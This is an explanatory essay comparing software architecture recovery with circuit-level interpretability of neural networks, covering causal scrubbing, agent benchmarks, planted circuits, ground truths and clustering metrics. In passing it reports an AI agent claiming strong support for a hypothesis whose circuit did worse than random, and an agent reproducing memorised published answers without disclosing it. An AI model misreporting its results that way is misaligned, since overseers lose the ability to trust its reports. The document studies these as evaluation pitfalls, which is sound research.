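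Redwood Research used the procedure on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This is more specific than a claim that the three heads matter, and it allows many more replacements that could prove it wrong.

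The hypothesis that every detail of the network matters gets a perfect score, because it doesn't let the procedure replace anything with a different value. A good score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis makes claims that the test could have contradicted. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the procedure can't rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it tests whether a unit treats the same inputs as equivalent as the hypothesis does, but not exactly how the unit represents the answer.

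### Reflexion categories for a circuit

The three categories of a reflexion model can make these scores easier to interpret. This is an inference from the two literatures, and the following network is invented.

Suppose a small network flags payments for review. Its inputs are whether a payment is large, whether it is foreign, and whether the payee is on a blocklist. Unit P switches on if the payment is both large and foreign. Unit Q switches on if the payee is blocked. The network flags the payment if either unit is on.

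A researcher guesses that P detects large payments and Q detects blocked foreign payees:

| Link | Expected | Present | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| large → P | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| blocked → Q | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| P → output | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Q → output | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| foreign → P | No | Yes | Divergence |
| foreign → Q | Yes | No | Absence |

The researcher then tries a simple form of scrubbing, which replaces only the signals the researcher considers irrelevant. P receives its "foreign" signal from another payment chosen at random. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally common, the new signal is wrong half the time. But it can affect the decision only for large payments to unblocked payees, a quarter of the total, so the network makes its usual decision 87.5% of the time.

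For large payments to unblocked payees, the scrubbed network agrees with the original only half the time, which is no better than chance. The overall score still makes the explanation seem nearly correct. If those payments made up just 2% of the test data, the score would be about 99%, even though the explanation would be no better.

The absence doesn't affect the score. If the researcher adds the link from "foreign" to P, the score rises to 100% while the false link to Q stays in the explanation. To find that mistake, the researcher has to change the "foreign" signal going into Q and see that Q doesn't respond. Unlike a single accuracy figure, a list of convergences, divergences and absences would prompt this test.

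The categories are harder to apply to a large trained network, where researchers have to choose which effects are too small to count. A low threshold would produce divergences almost everywhere. Murphy and colleagues saw something similar in a student compiler written in Ada, where nearly every pair of components had an unexpected link. Those links helped explain why students had such trouble changing the compiler, but divergences throughout a transformer may only mean that the threshold is too low.

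### How experts choose what to check

Experienced programmers don't test every link, and they usually try to understand only as much of a program as their task requires. Biggerstaff and colleagues observed that someone facing a large unfamiliar program starts by reading the names and comments. They also gave their program-understanding tools to users at about a dozen sites. Most of these users were short of time, so they printed an overview and went straight to the code causing problems. They rarely used the automatic clustering.

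Nanda's notes from the call with Itay Yona describe a similar approach to binaries. Yona runs the program on many inputs, guesses how it might work inside, and looks for inputs on which the competing guesses would give different results. The aim is to narrow down the guesses with a few pieces of information.

One example is finding the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up, and a program has to call the operating system to show one. A reverse engineer can therefore set the program to pause at every such call, enter a wrong number, and see which call it reaches. The list of functions running at that moment leads back to the check. Circuit researchers often work backwards in much the same way, from the output to the attention heads that wrote the answer.

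Yona's other main clue is a motif, a pattern that rarely appears outside code with a particular purpose. Nanda suggests training a small model on a behaviour, learning what its circuit looks like, and then searching for the same pattern in a large model, but would treat a match only as loose evidence. That caution seems right, because a motif is informative only if it's rare elsewhere, and researchers know much less about which patterns are rare in networks than reverse engineers know about which are rare in binaries.

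According to Yona, beginners often get lost in the details, while experts think about what the program is doing and look at the details only later. Beginners do need to learn the details first, but many never start working the way experts do. Nanda thought that interpretability was mostly still at the earlier stage, building intuitions by studying small cases closely. Experts' shortcuts work because they have seen hundreds of similar programs, and nobody has yet reverse-engineered hundreds of large networks.

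### The risk of confirmation bias

Starting from a guess makes it easy to notice only the evidence that fits. The Excel engineer said the method "definitely confirmed suspicions about the structure of Excel", as quoted in University of Washington course slides. The engineer also liked how easy it was to ignore uninteresting parts. That saved time, but a wrong idea about which parts were uninteresting could have gone uncorrected for all four weeks.

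Reflexion models offer some protection. The engineer chooses the design and the map, but the tool lists every difference it finds in the mapped code, including the 46 links the engineer didn't expect. Murphy and colleagues later let engineers hide links after investigating them, but the tool shows a hidden link again if the code behind it changes.

A researcher studying a network has to create this protection deliberately. If switching off a head makes the behaviour worse, the head matters, but several explanations of what it does would predict the same result. It is better to look for inputs for which those explanations predict different results, as Yona does. It also helps to write down the expected result before running the experiment, as the interchange test requires.

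An explanation can sound convincing and still fail such tests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find its causes. AI agents were then asked to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that such a tool helped agents audit a misaligned model, since the tasks were different. But it is a reason to judge an explanation by its predictions rather than by how insightful it seems.

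### Language models as circuit explainers

Language models can now do much of the guessing and testing themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. The benchmark has 84 small transformer circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to follow given programs, so the components' roles are known. The agent receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, then has to explain each component and work out the overall task.

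Khan and colleagues built HyVE, an agent that observes a component, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and writes and runs the code. HyVE is instructed to reject the hypothesis if the result is ambiguous. It gets up to three attempts per component, and if no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

One circuit computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE found that the first component gave nearly identical outputs for every letter except "x", for which the output was very different. It hypothesized that the component detects "x" and tested this by swapping the outputs for "x" and another letter. The swaps had 97% and 99% of the effect of actually changing the letter, and the explanation was correct.

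The overall results were as follows. The row on test plans comes from human ratings of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
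| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because there are only five types of role, and each belongs either to attention heads or to MLP blocks. By the benchmark's counts, always guessing the most common type for each kind of component would be right 64% of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them.

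The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of mistakes with array shapes or library functions. Other plans tested only part of the hypothesis. One agent proposed that a component in a spam detector combined information from earlier words, but its test could show only that the component mattered, not that it combined information.

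Testing improved the answers with two of the four models. Without it, the share of tasks that HyVE identified correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but hardly changed with the other two.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, using the same Claude model. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. This is another case where a single accuracy figure leaves out a lot, because an agent can identify the task correctly without explaining the circuit.

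A final test used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged how well Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini explained the circuit's 10 components. Claude got 8 right and 2 partly right, GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right, and Gemini got 1 right and 2 partly right. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the answer was visible in that component's activations. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but Gemini had given the best explanations on the benchmark, so success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

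All four models are well behind today's best, which probably avoid many of the coding errors and may also design better tests. The benchmark still leaves out a lot of the work, because people had already found the circuits and chosen the behaviours worth explaining. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants and keeping failed or incomplete experiments visible, so that a person can see which explanations have passed a test.

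People can also limit what an agent may propose. In *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems*, Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues (2026) do this for robot software with a blueprint of the kinds of parts and connections that such a system can have. A conventional program checks the language model's diagrams against the blueprint. In their earlier work, the blueprint reduced the number of invented parts, but the model still missed real ones in complicated systems. They now have the model list the parts and how the system starts them before it draws the whole design, so an engineer has something to check at each stage.

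## Obtaining a known answer to check against

Khan and colleagues could grade HyVE's explanations only because they already knew what each component did. For most programs, and for nearly all trained networks, nobody has a correct answer to grade against. Software researchers get one by asking the program's developers. Nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained network learns, so interpretability researchers often build networks whose algorithm they already know.

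### How engineers certify an architecture

A ground-truth architecture is a decomposition of a program that the program's developers have checked and certified. In a 2012 talk, Garcia, Krka and colleagues noted that existing ones covered smaller systems or were very coarse, and proposed a process for making better ones. A "recoverer" does most of the recovery, and a "certifier", an architect or engineer of the system, corrects it. This division matters because the few people who know a large system well rarely have time to document it.

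The recoverer assigns code to components according to mapping principles. Generic principles apply to any software, domain principles come from the program's subject, and application principles come from the particular program. The system's context, such as the platform it runs on, can affect all of them. In the household program, the generic principle of keeping connected files together might put `rules` with the two readers, as Bunch did. A recoverer who knows the domain principle that finance programs usually separate importing payments from categorising them would move `rules` to the analysis component.

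The process has eight steps. The recoverer gathers the domain and application principles, chooses an automatic recovery technique, extracts the facts the technique needs from the code, and runs the technique. They then revise the result using the principles and identify the utility components. The certifier reviews this draft, and the recoverer makes the changes the certifier suggests.

*Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures* (Garcia, Krka and colleagues, 2013) reports using the process on four open-source systems and describes the engineers' involvement as limited but critical. Lutellier and colleagues report that the recoverers still spent an average of 107 hours per system, for systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines.

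Chromium was a much bigger job. After its developer rejected ACDC's clusters, Lutellier and colleagues wrote a simple program to produce a better draft. It read the build files to find each file's module. If all of a module's files were inside another module's folder, the program treated the first module as part of the second.

This draft also had mistakes. For example, it put the modules `webkit_gpu` and `content_gpu` in different clusters because their folders are far apart, although both help display content using the graphics processor. After correcting such errors by hand, the researchers sent the developers a list of clusters and a diagram of how they interact. In several meetings, a developer checked whether each cluster's name made sense and whether it contained the right files. Some disagreements came from errors in the draft and others from bugs in Chromium's own module definitions,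 and it took two years to get a certified answer.

The five systems in the study have quite different ground truths:

| System | Files | Certified components | Files per component | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 18,698 | 67 | 279 | Researchers' draft, certified by a main developer |
| ITK | 7,310 | 11 | 665 | ITK's developers, after they reorganised the code |
| Bash | 373 | 14 | 27 | Researchers' recovery, certified by the sole maintainer |
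| Hadoop | 591 | 67 | 9 | Earlier recovery, converted from classes to files |
| ArchStudio | 604 | 57 | 11 | Earlier recovery, corrected by the primary architect |

ArchStudio's architect had to correct the earlier version of the ground truth because it contained inconsistencies and left out some files. So even an established ground truth can contain errors as well as debatable choices.

### Why a certified answer can mislead

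A typical component in ITK's ground truth has about 75 times as many files as one in Hadoop's. Some of this difference probably reflects how much detail people wanted rather than how the programs work. Medvidović's *Stemming Architectural Decay in Software Systems* lists two ground truths for the same version of Linux, with 7 and 120 components, and two for the same version of Mozilla, with 10 and 233. All four could be reasonable descriptions, but a method that finds 100 components in Linux would look like a poor match for the 7-component ground truth and a promising one for the 120-component ground truth.

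Google's developers saw Chromium as small components nested inside larger ones, and its ground truth originally had several levels of detail. But most recovery methods return a single level, so Lutellier and colleagues flattened the ground truth by merging each module with its submodules. As a result, a method can score lower for correctly separating two submodules.

Link and colleagues argued in 2019 that ground truths are limited by the way researchers make them. A draft from an automatic tool influences the expert who corrects it, which may later give similar tools an advantage. Human judgement also makes the answer partly subjective. Because the answer is a set of clusters, it can't be used to grade a method that describes the system in some other way. The usual similarity scores also don't reflect the clusters' names or purposes.

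Lutellier and colleagues, who had used a different tool for the drafts in their earlier work, argue instead that extensive checking by hand removes the draft's influence. This is plausible for obvious errors, like the separated graphics modules. But an expert may leave a grouping alone because it is acceptable, even if they would not have chosen it.

In ArchStudio, copying the program's folders matched 74% of the certified components by more than half, while the best result from ACDC was 56%. The developers may have organised their folders according to the architecture, or the folders may have influenced the people who wrote the ground truth, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers could test this by giving different drafts of the same system to different recoverers and developers and seeing whether they end up with the same answer. Lutellier and colleagues suggest something similar for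 future work, but it would multiply the already large amount of work involved.

Researchers can also use a ground truth in ways that inflate their methods' scores. In an earlier comparison of recovery methods, Garcia and two colleagues tried different numbers of clusters and kept the number that gave each method its best score. They also tuned ARC's number of concerns, and for a method whose results varied between runs, they kept the best of three. Link and colleagues object that these scores don't show how well the methods would work for a maintainer, who can't tune them this way.

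Lutellier and colleagues avoided some of this by reporting averages instead of the best results, but they still centred the range of cluster counts on the correct number. For ArchStudio, which has 57 certified components, they averaged over runs that produced 40 to 80 clusters.

Because certification takes so much work, researchers also keep using the same few systems. The Linux version with two ground truths dates from 1996 and the Mozilla version from 2003. For their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues searched for as many projects with human-labelled architectures as possible and found nine. After many years of tuning on so few systems, a method may do well because its designers have learned what these particular answers look like.

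### Have language models already seen the answers?

A language model may have learned the answers themselves during training. Anyone, including companies that collect training data, can download the certified architectures of all five systems in the table from Purdue University's *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies*.

Benchmarks for fixing software bugs have the same problem, because they also rely on popular open-source projects. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because of concerns about contamination. *BenchChecker* describes a way to estimate from a model's text output alone whether its training data included a benchmark item. The method worked on three open models whose training data the researchers knew. It can also be run on closed models, but nobody can check those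 results against the training data.

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler way to check whether leaked answers affected SemRef, their method for correcting recovered architectures. Three of their nine ground truths, including the one for Libxml2, came out after October 2023, the knowledge cutoff of the language model they used, GPT-4o-mini. SemRef did about equally well on all the projects on four of their five scores, and they concluded that leaked answers had little effect.

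This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing three projects with six would probably reveal only a large effect. The model could also have read Libxml2's code and documentation long before anyone published a certified architecture. Newer models have later cutoffs, so researchers who use them can't rely on those three projects.

Interpretability researchers have found that a model could recall a published answer from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether it could reproduce six published circuit analyses. They gave it the components of each circuit to explain, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But when they asked Claude about the indirect object identification circuit without letting it run any experiments, it still listed specific heads and their roles.

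The agent's work gave little sign of this. It didn't mention recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. To see how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it must have been using the experiments to some extent. With fewer shuffled results, its accuracy barely changed, which could mean it was relying on memory or could still see the pattern in the data.

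Architecture researchers could easily borrow the direct question by asking a model to list Bash's components and the files in each before showing it the code. A model that can do this is clearly unsuitable for the test, though one that fails may still know things that help it.

Published circuits are also weak as ground truths because the people who found them didn't build the network, so they are more like recoverers without a certifier. Earlier researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that questioned the label would have lost marks for a reasonable objection.

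Researchers still use published circuits this way. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes ten tasks in which agents try to replicate well-known circuits, which it treats as documented ground truth. It also examines the agents' code and results, which catches some errors without an answer key. For example, one agent reported strong support for its hypothesis about indirect object identification, although its circuit had performed worse than random.

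### Compiling a program into a network

Planting a mechanism means putting an algorithm into a network so that the right answer is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this with a compiler. The programmer writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer, and the compiler translates it into weights.

One of its examples is the task from the circuit that HyVE explained, computing the fraction of letters so far that are "x". If isxⱼ is 1 when letter j is an "x" and 0 otherwise, the output at position i is

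fracᵢ = (1/i) · Σⱼ≤ᵢ isxⱼ

For the input "xacx", the values of isx are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations, in which the letters lead to isx and isx leads to frac.
2. It works out which values each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation separately. Computing isx needs only one letter at a time, so it becomes an MLP block. Averaging needs information from several positions, so it becomes an attention head that gives equal weight to every letter so far.
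4. It assigns these parts to layers, making sure that isx comes before the average that uses it.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The resulting network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds isx and one holds frac. The network has two attention layers and two MLP layers because the layers have to alternate and start with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

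So the network comes with a complete and correct explanation, which no one has for Chromium. But it looks very little like a trained network, because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its variables overlap. A circuit-finding method might do well on it just by keeping every nonzero part, which would be useless on an ordinary model.

Lindner and colleagues made their networks somewhat more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while keeping the computation the same. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition. But compression doesn't change the rest of the structure, so a layer that did nothing before still does nothing.

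### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use training to get more natural weights in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. They start with a new network and choose which of its parts should carry out each step of the known algorithm. During training, they repeatedly copy values from one run into another, as in the interchange interventions described earlier, and penalise the network if it responds differently from the algorithm.

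Let H be the simple algorithm and L the network. H(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on input b when variable V takes its value from input s, and Π(V) is the part of the network that should store V. The existing method, interchange intervention training, minimises

Σ Loss(H(b, V ← s), L(b, Π(V) ← s))

This doesn't restrict the parts of the network that aren't supposed to do anything. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One unit stores 3x + 2, two spare units store x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The network always gives the right answer, and copying the first unit's value from another run has exactly the expected effect. But each spare unit still affects the output. If x is 1 and the first spare unit takes its value from a run where x is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

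Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty:

Σ Loss(y_b, L(b, U ← s))

Here U is a part of the network with no counterpart in the algorithm, and y_b is the correct output for b. The penalty discourages the network from using U, because replacing U's value should not change the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave the intended output every time on separate test data.

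InterpBench also tested whether its networks behaved like ordinary ones. For 11 randomly chosen tasks, it removed the parts that ACDC, a circuit-finding method, had rejected at various thresholds and measured how accuracy changed. The InterpBench networks resembled normally trained ones more closely than Tracr's did, and their weights were distributed more naturally.

Knowing the correct answer let Gupta and colleagues compare circuit-finding methods directly. ACDC (circuits) clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components, although earlier comparisons without planted circuits had been much less clear. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC. Plain EAP did poorly, as one might expect, since it can give an important connection a score of zero.

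The benchmark is less informative about feature-finding methods. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The training ensures that spare parts don't matter for inputs like those in the task, but they might matter for unusual inputs.

There may also be a problem similar to the one Link and colleagues described for software, although this is an inference from how the networks are trained. Training rewards a network for having a circuit that shows up clearly when someone replaces activations. Circuit-finding methods such as ACDC also replace activations, so they may recover these circuits more easily than those in ordinary models.

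### Scoring methods without a planted answer

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests methods on language models whose true circuits nobody knows. It covers four tasks and five models and is designed to answer two questions.

The circuit track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. It measures a circuit's faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's outputs when everything outside it is ablated, and does not compare the circuit with a correct one. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or importance scores that can produce them. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and uses the area under the curve as the score, so a method scores better if its small circuits are faithful.

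In the other track, researchers try to find where a model stores a particular variable. They submit a location and a way to translate the activations there into features. The benchmark changes the relevant feature and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Here people do supply part of the answer, because they must decide in advance which variable to look for and what effect changing it should have.

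Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on attribution or on learning a mask were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables. It uses examples of the variable to learn which directions in activation space store it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a later competition that used the benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. In the variable track, methods with more complicated, nonlinear translations did substantially better. That result is harder to interpret, because a higher score could mean that researchers have found how the model stores the variable, or that their translation is doing some of the computation itself.

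TurboMQ, a software metric, also scores a recovery without a certified answer, by counting links within and between components. The circuit track has a better basis for its scores because it tests what the network does. But two different circuits can reproduce the same outputs, and the benchmark has no independent record of which one the model uses.

### Exact answers or natural systems?

Planted mechanisms, such as the program in a Tracr network, are much better for finding out exactly where a method fails. A recovered circuit that contradicts the program is wrong, whereas a mismatch between a recovered architecture and Chromium's ground truth could come from a mistake in the recovery, the draft, the developer's judgement or the build files.

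Certified software such as Chromium is better evidence that a method works on real systems, because its developers wrote it for practical use rather than to test recovery methods. A method that works on a planted mechanism may fail on an ordinary network, as Gemini's poor results on Llama-3-8B suggested.

Planted mechanisms also take much less work to produce. An InterpBench network usually trains in one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, and GPT-4 wrote 26 of the collection's programs. Researchers can therefore make new networks for each test and keep them private, which largely solves the contamination problem. Khan and colleagues used the public collection but left out indirect object identification because the models might have memorized it. AI agents can now write more complicated programs directly into weights, as with the Breakout network, which could make future planted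 mechanisms harder to guess.

Software researchers could also plant a known answer by having people or AI agents write a large program to a prescribed architecture, then keeping the design secret. The researchers would know the exact architecture, and there would be no published discussion of it. But the program wouldn't have gone through years of hurried changes by people who didn't know the design, and those changes are a large part of what makes real architectures hard to recover.

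### What could replace the missing developer?

A developer can tell researchers which parts of a program belong together and what each group is for. Haklay and colleagues propose using a trained network itself to find which of its parts belong together, though not what each group is for. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

They test each pair of heads in two ways. One exchange swaps the weights that determine where the heads attend, known as the KQ circuit. The other swaps the weights that determine what information they copy, the OV circuit. The distance between the heads is

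d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions change after each swap. They then calculate a silhouette score for a proposed grouping, which compares each head's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and well separated. A negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

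Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. Groupings published by human researchers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the tasks, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. In the fifth, indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

This test is useful for choosing between several runs of an agent when no expert answer exists. But the published groupings scored only a little above zero, so either they aren't very good or the test misses much of what makes heads similar. Two heads that barely affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things.

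The test also can't supply the other thing a developer knows, which is what each group of components does. It might show that three heads belong together, but it would give the same score whether a researcher called them "name movers" or "previous-token heads". To choose between those labels, the researcher has to predict how the heads would behave under each one, then intervene on them to see which prediction is right.

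## Scoring a recovery against the known answer

Software researchers have several scores for how close a recovery comes to the known answer, and the same recovery can look mediocre on one and perfect on another. They also have to check whether something much simpler would have scored just as well. Both problems have now appeared in comparisons of circuits.

### Three similarity scores

MoJoFM counts moves and joins. A move takes one file out of its cluster and puts it in another, which may be new. A join merges two whole clusters. If A is the recovered grouping and B is the certified one,

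MoJoFM = (1 − mno(A, B) / max mno(∀A, B)) × 100%

where mno(A, B) is the smallest number of moves and joins that turn A into B. The denominator is the number that the worst possible grouping of the same files would need.

This assumes that both groupings contain the same files, which is unrealistic for two versions of a changing program. Le, Behnamghader and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Change in Open-Source Software Systems*, therefore introduced a2a, short for "architecture-to-architecture":

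a2a = (1 − mto(A, B) / (aco(A) + aco(B))) × 100%

Here mto(A, B) is the smallest number of operations that turn A into B, and aco(A) is the number needed to build A from nothing. The allowed operations are adding or removing a cluster or a file, and moving a file. A new file takes two operations, one to add it to the architecture and one to move it into a cluster.

Coverage looks at individual components. The overlap between a recovered cluster c and a certified component d is

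|c ∩ d| / max(|c|, |d|)

Coverage is the percentage of certified components that overlap with at least one recovered cluster by more than a chosen threshold. Lutellier and colleagues used thresholds of 50%, 33% and 10%, and called the resulting matches majority, moderate and weak.

### One small case scored by hand

Suppose a program has six files, and its developers certify two components, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. A recovery method returns three pairs, {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}. The table also scores two trivial answers, one that puts all the files in a single component and one that puts each file in its own.

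| Recovered grouping | MoJoFM | a2a | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| One cluster of six files | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Six clusters of one file | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Under MoJoFM, the three pairs need two operations: moving c in with a and b, and moving d in with e and f. The worst groupings need four, such as the six single files, which need four joins. The score is therefore 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

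For a2a, the same two moves leave an empty cluster, and removing it is a third operation. Building the three pairs from nothing takes 15 operations (three clusters created, six files added, six files moved), and building the certified architecture takes 14. The score is 1 − 3/(15 + 14), or about 90%.

{a, b} shares two files with {a, b, c}, and the larger set has three files, so they overlap by 67%. {e, f} and {d, e, f} also overlap by 67%. Both certified components pass the threshold, so coverage is 100%.

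The single large cluster needs three moves to match the known answer, so its MoJoFM score is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. The a2a metric also counts creating a new cluster, so the score there is 1 − 4/27, or about 85%. The cluster's coverage is 0% because it overlaps with each certified component by exactly 50% and the rule requires more than 50%. If the rule required *at least* 50%, its coverage would be 100%.

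The scores differ so much partly because they have different denominators. MoJoFM divides by the worst case, so its scores can fall to zero. The denominator of a2a is mostly the cost of adding and placing the files, which is the same for both architectures and has little to do with how well the groupings agree, so no grouping of these six files can score below 75% on a2a. Coverage doesn't count the pair {c, d}, which is the method's only real mistake.

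Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Le and colleagues divided by the number of clusters in the first of the two architectures, because they wanted to know how many components of one version survived in another. If we put the recovered architecture first, two of its three clusters have a match, so the coverage of the three pairs is 67%.

### Correcting for chance

The narrow range of a2a also affects real results. Zhang and colleagues compared their method SARIF with nine older technique variants on nine systems, and the average a2a scores ran only from 80% to 87%. One of the techniques at 80% was LIMBO, which merges clusters so as to lose the least information about their dependencies, and it averaged zero on a score that corrects for chance.

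That score is the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which statisticians have long used to compare groupings. It counts the pairs of files that are together in both groupings, then compares this with the number expected by chance:

ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

In the small case, both groupings put file a with b and file e with f, so they share 2 pairs. Out of 15 possible pairs, the recovery puts 3 together and the certified architecture puts 6 together. Random groupings with the same cluster sizes would share 3 × 6 / 15 = 1.2 pairs on average. The maximum in the formula is the average of 3 and 6, which is 4.5. The ARI is therefore (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or 24%. Both lazy answers get exactly 0%.

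This seems a much fairer description of the three pairs than 90% or 100%. The recovery found something, but not very much.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the scores. They started with the certified architecture of Hadoop and gradually merged its components, which should make every score fall. ARI and MoJoFM did fall, but a2a fell much less. Coverage jumped up and down, but with a 10% threshold it stayed at 100% throughout. They then took artificial data with nine well-separated clusters and divided it into between 1 and 30 clusters. MoJoFM was close to 100% for every grouping with more than nine clusters.

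MoJoFM favors methods that produce many small clusters, because joining two clusters counts as one operation regardless of their size. If a method splits a component of 200 files into two halves, one join repairs the mistake. If it merges two components of 100 files each, the repair takes 100 moves. On ArchStudio, the clustering method ACDC produced about 240 clusters and SARIF produced 25. ACDC scored higher on MoJoFM, but SARIF did better on the other four scores.

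The choice of score can also change how large an improvement looks. SARIF's 36.1% advantage over the best earlier results is an average of five relative gains, which range from 3% on a2a to 78% on ARI. For SemRef, a later method that uses a language model to correct recovered architectures, Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 118.57% on MoJoFM, but none of its normalised gains is above 43.35%. Both kinds of figure are legitimate, but a low starting score can easily make a relative gain large.

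### Perfect scores for useless answers

Lutellier and colleagues point out that a program would score 100% on MoJoFM if it returned an architecture containing only one made-up file. MoJoFM assumes that the recovered and real architectures contain the same files, so it doesn't penalize the program for leaving out the real files.

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary experiments. When Lutellier and colleagues left out calls whose target depends on dynamic binding, many files dropped out of the dependency graph and some MoJoFM scores went up. Putting the missing files in their own cluster before scoring only partly solved the problem.

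TurboMQ, the score that Bunch maximises, has different loopholes. It is a sum over clusters, so groupings with many clusters tend to score higher. ACDC's TurboMQ for Chromium was 400 times as high as the other techniques' scores. Lutellier and colleagues therefore divided the total by the number of clusters and called the result normalized TurboMQ.

That created a new way to inflate the score. If a method puts every file in one cluster, no links lead out of it, and the score is 100%. For the household program, the engineer's three components score 36% on normalized TurboMQ and the two clusters Bunch selects score 80%, so putting all six files in one cluster beats both. A method can also score 100% by making each piece of a disconnected dependency graph its own cluster. Lutellier and colleagues checked by hand that none of their recovered architectures was a single cluster, but disconnected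 graphs did inflate some of their results.

Using several scores helps, because a trick that works on one will often fail on another. The invented file would score very badly on a2a, and the single cluster gets an ARI of zero. But several scores can still miss the same error. Lutellier and colleagues also point out that metrics alone can't establish whether an architecture with an a2a score of 90% is good enough for maintenance, which is what a maintainer needs to know. The three pairs in the small case had such a score, and a maintainer who relied on them would be wrong about the boundary between the two components.

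### Do recovery techniques beat simple baselines?

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) tested six techniques against eight carefully verified architectures. ACDC and ARC routinely did better than the other four, but even the best had "surprisingly low accuracy".

Low accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would score. Lutellier and colleagues therefore ran the same techniques, in nine variants, alongside two baselines. One treats the program's directories as its components. They argued that a technique doesn't help a project if it can't improve on the directories the developers already have. The other baseline is k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that isn't specific to software. It groups files that depend on similar sets of files.

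The table gives MoJoFM scores. For the techniques and k-means, it shows the best result from any of the file-level dependency data, which favors both.

| System | Best recovery technique | k-means | Directories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 57% | 59% | 57% |
| Chromium | 73% | 45% | 69% |
| ITK | 60% | 61% | 59% |
| ArchStudio | 78% | 44% | 88% |
| Hadoop | 41% | 30% | 63% |

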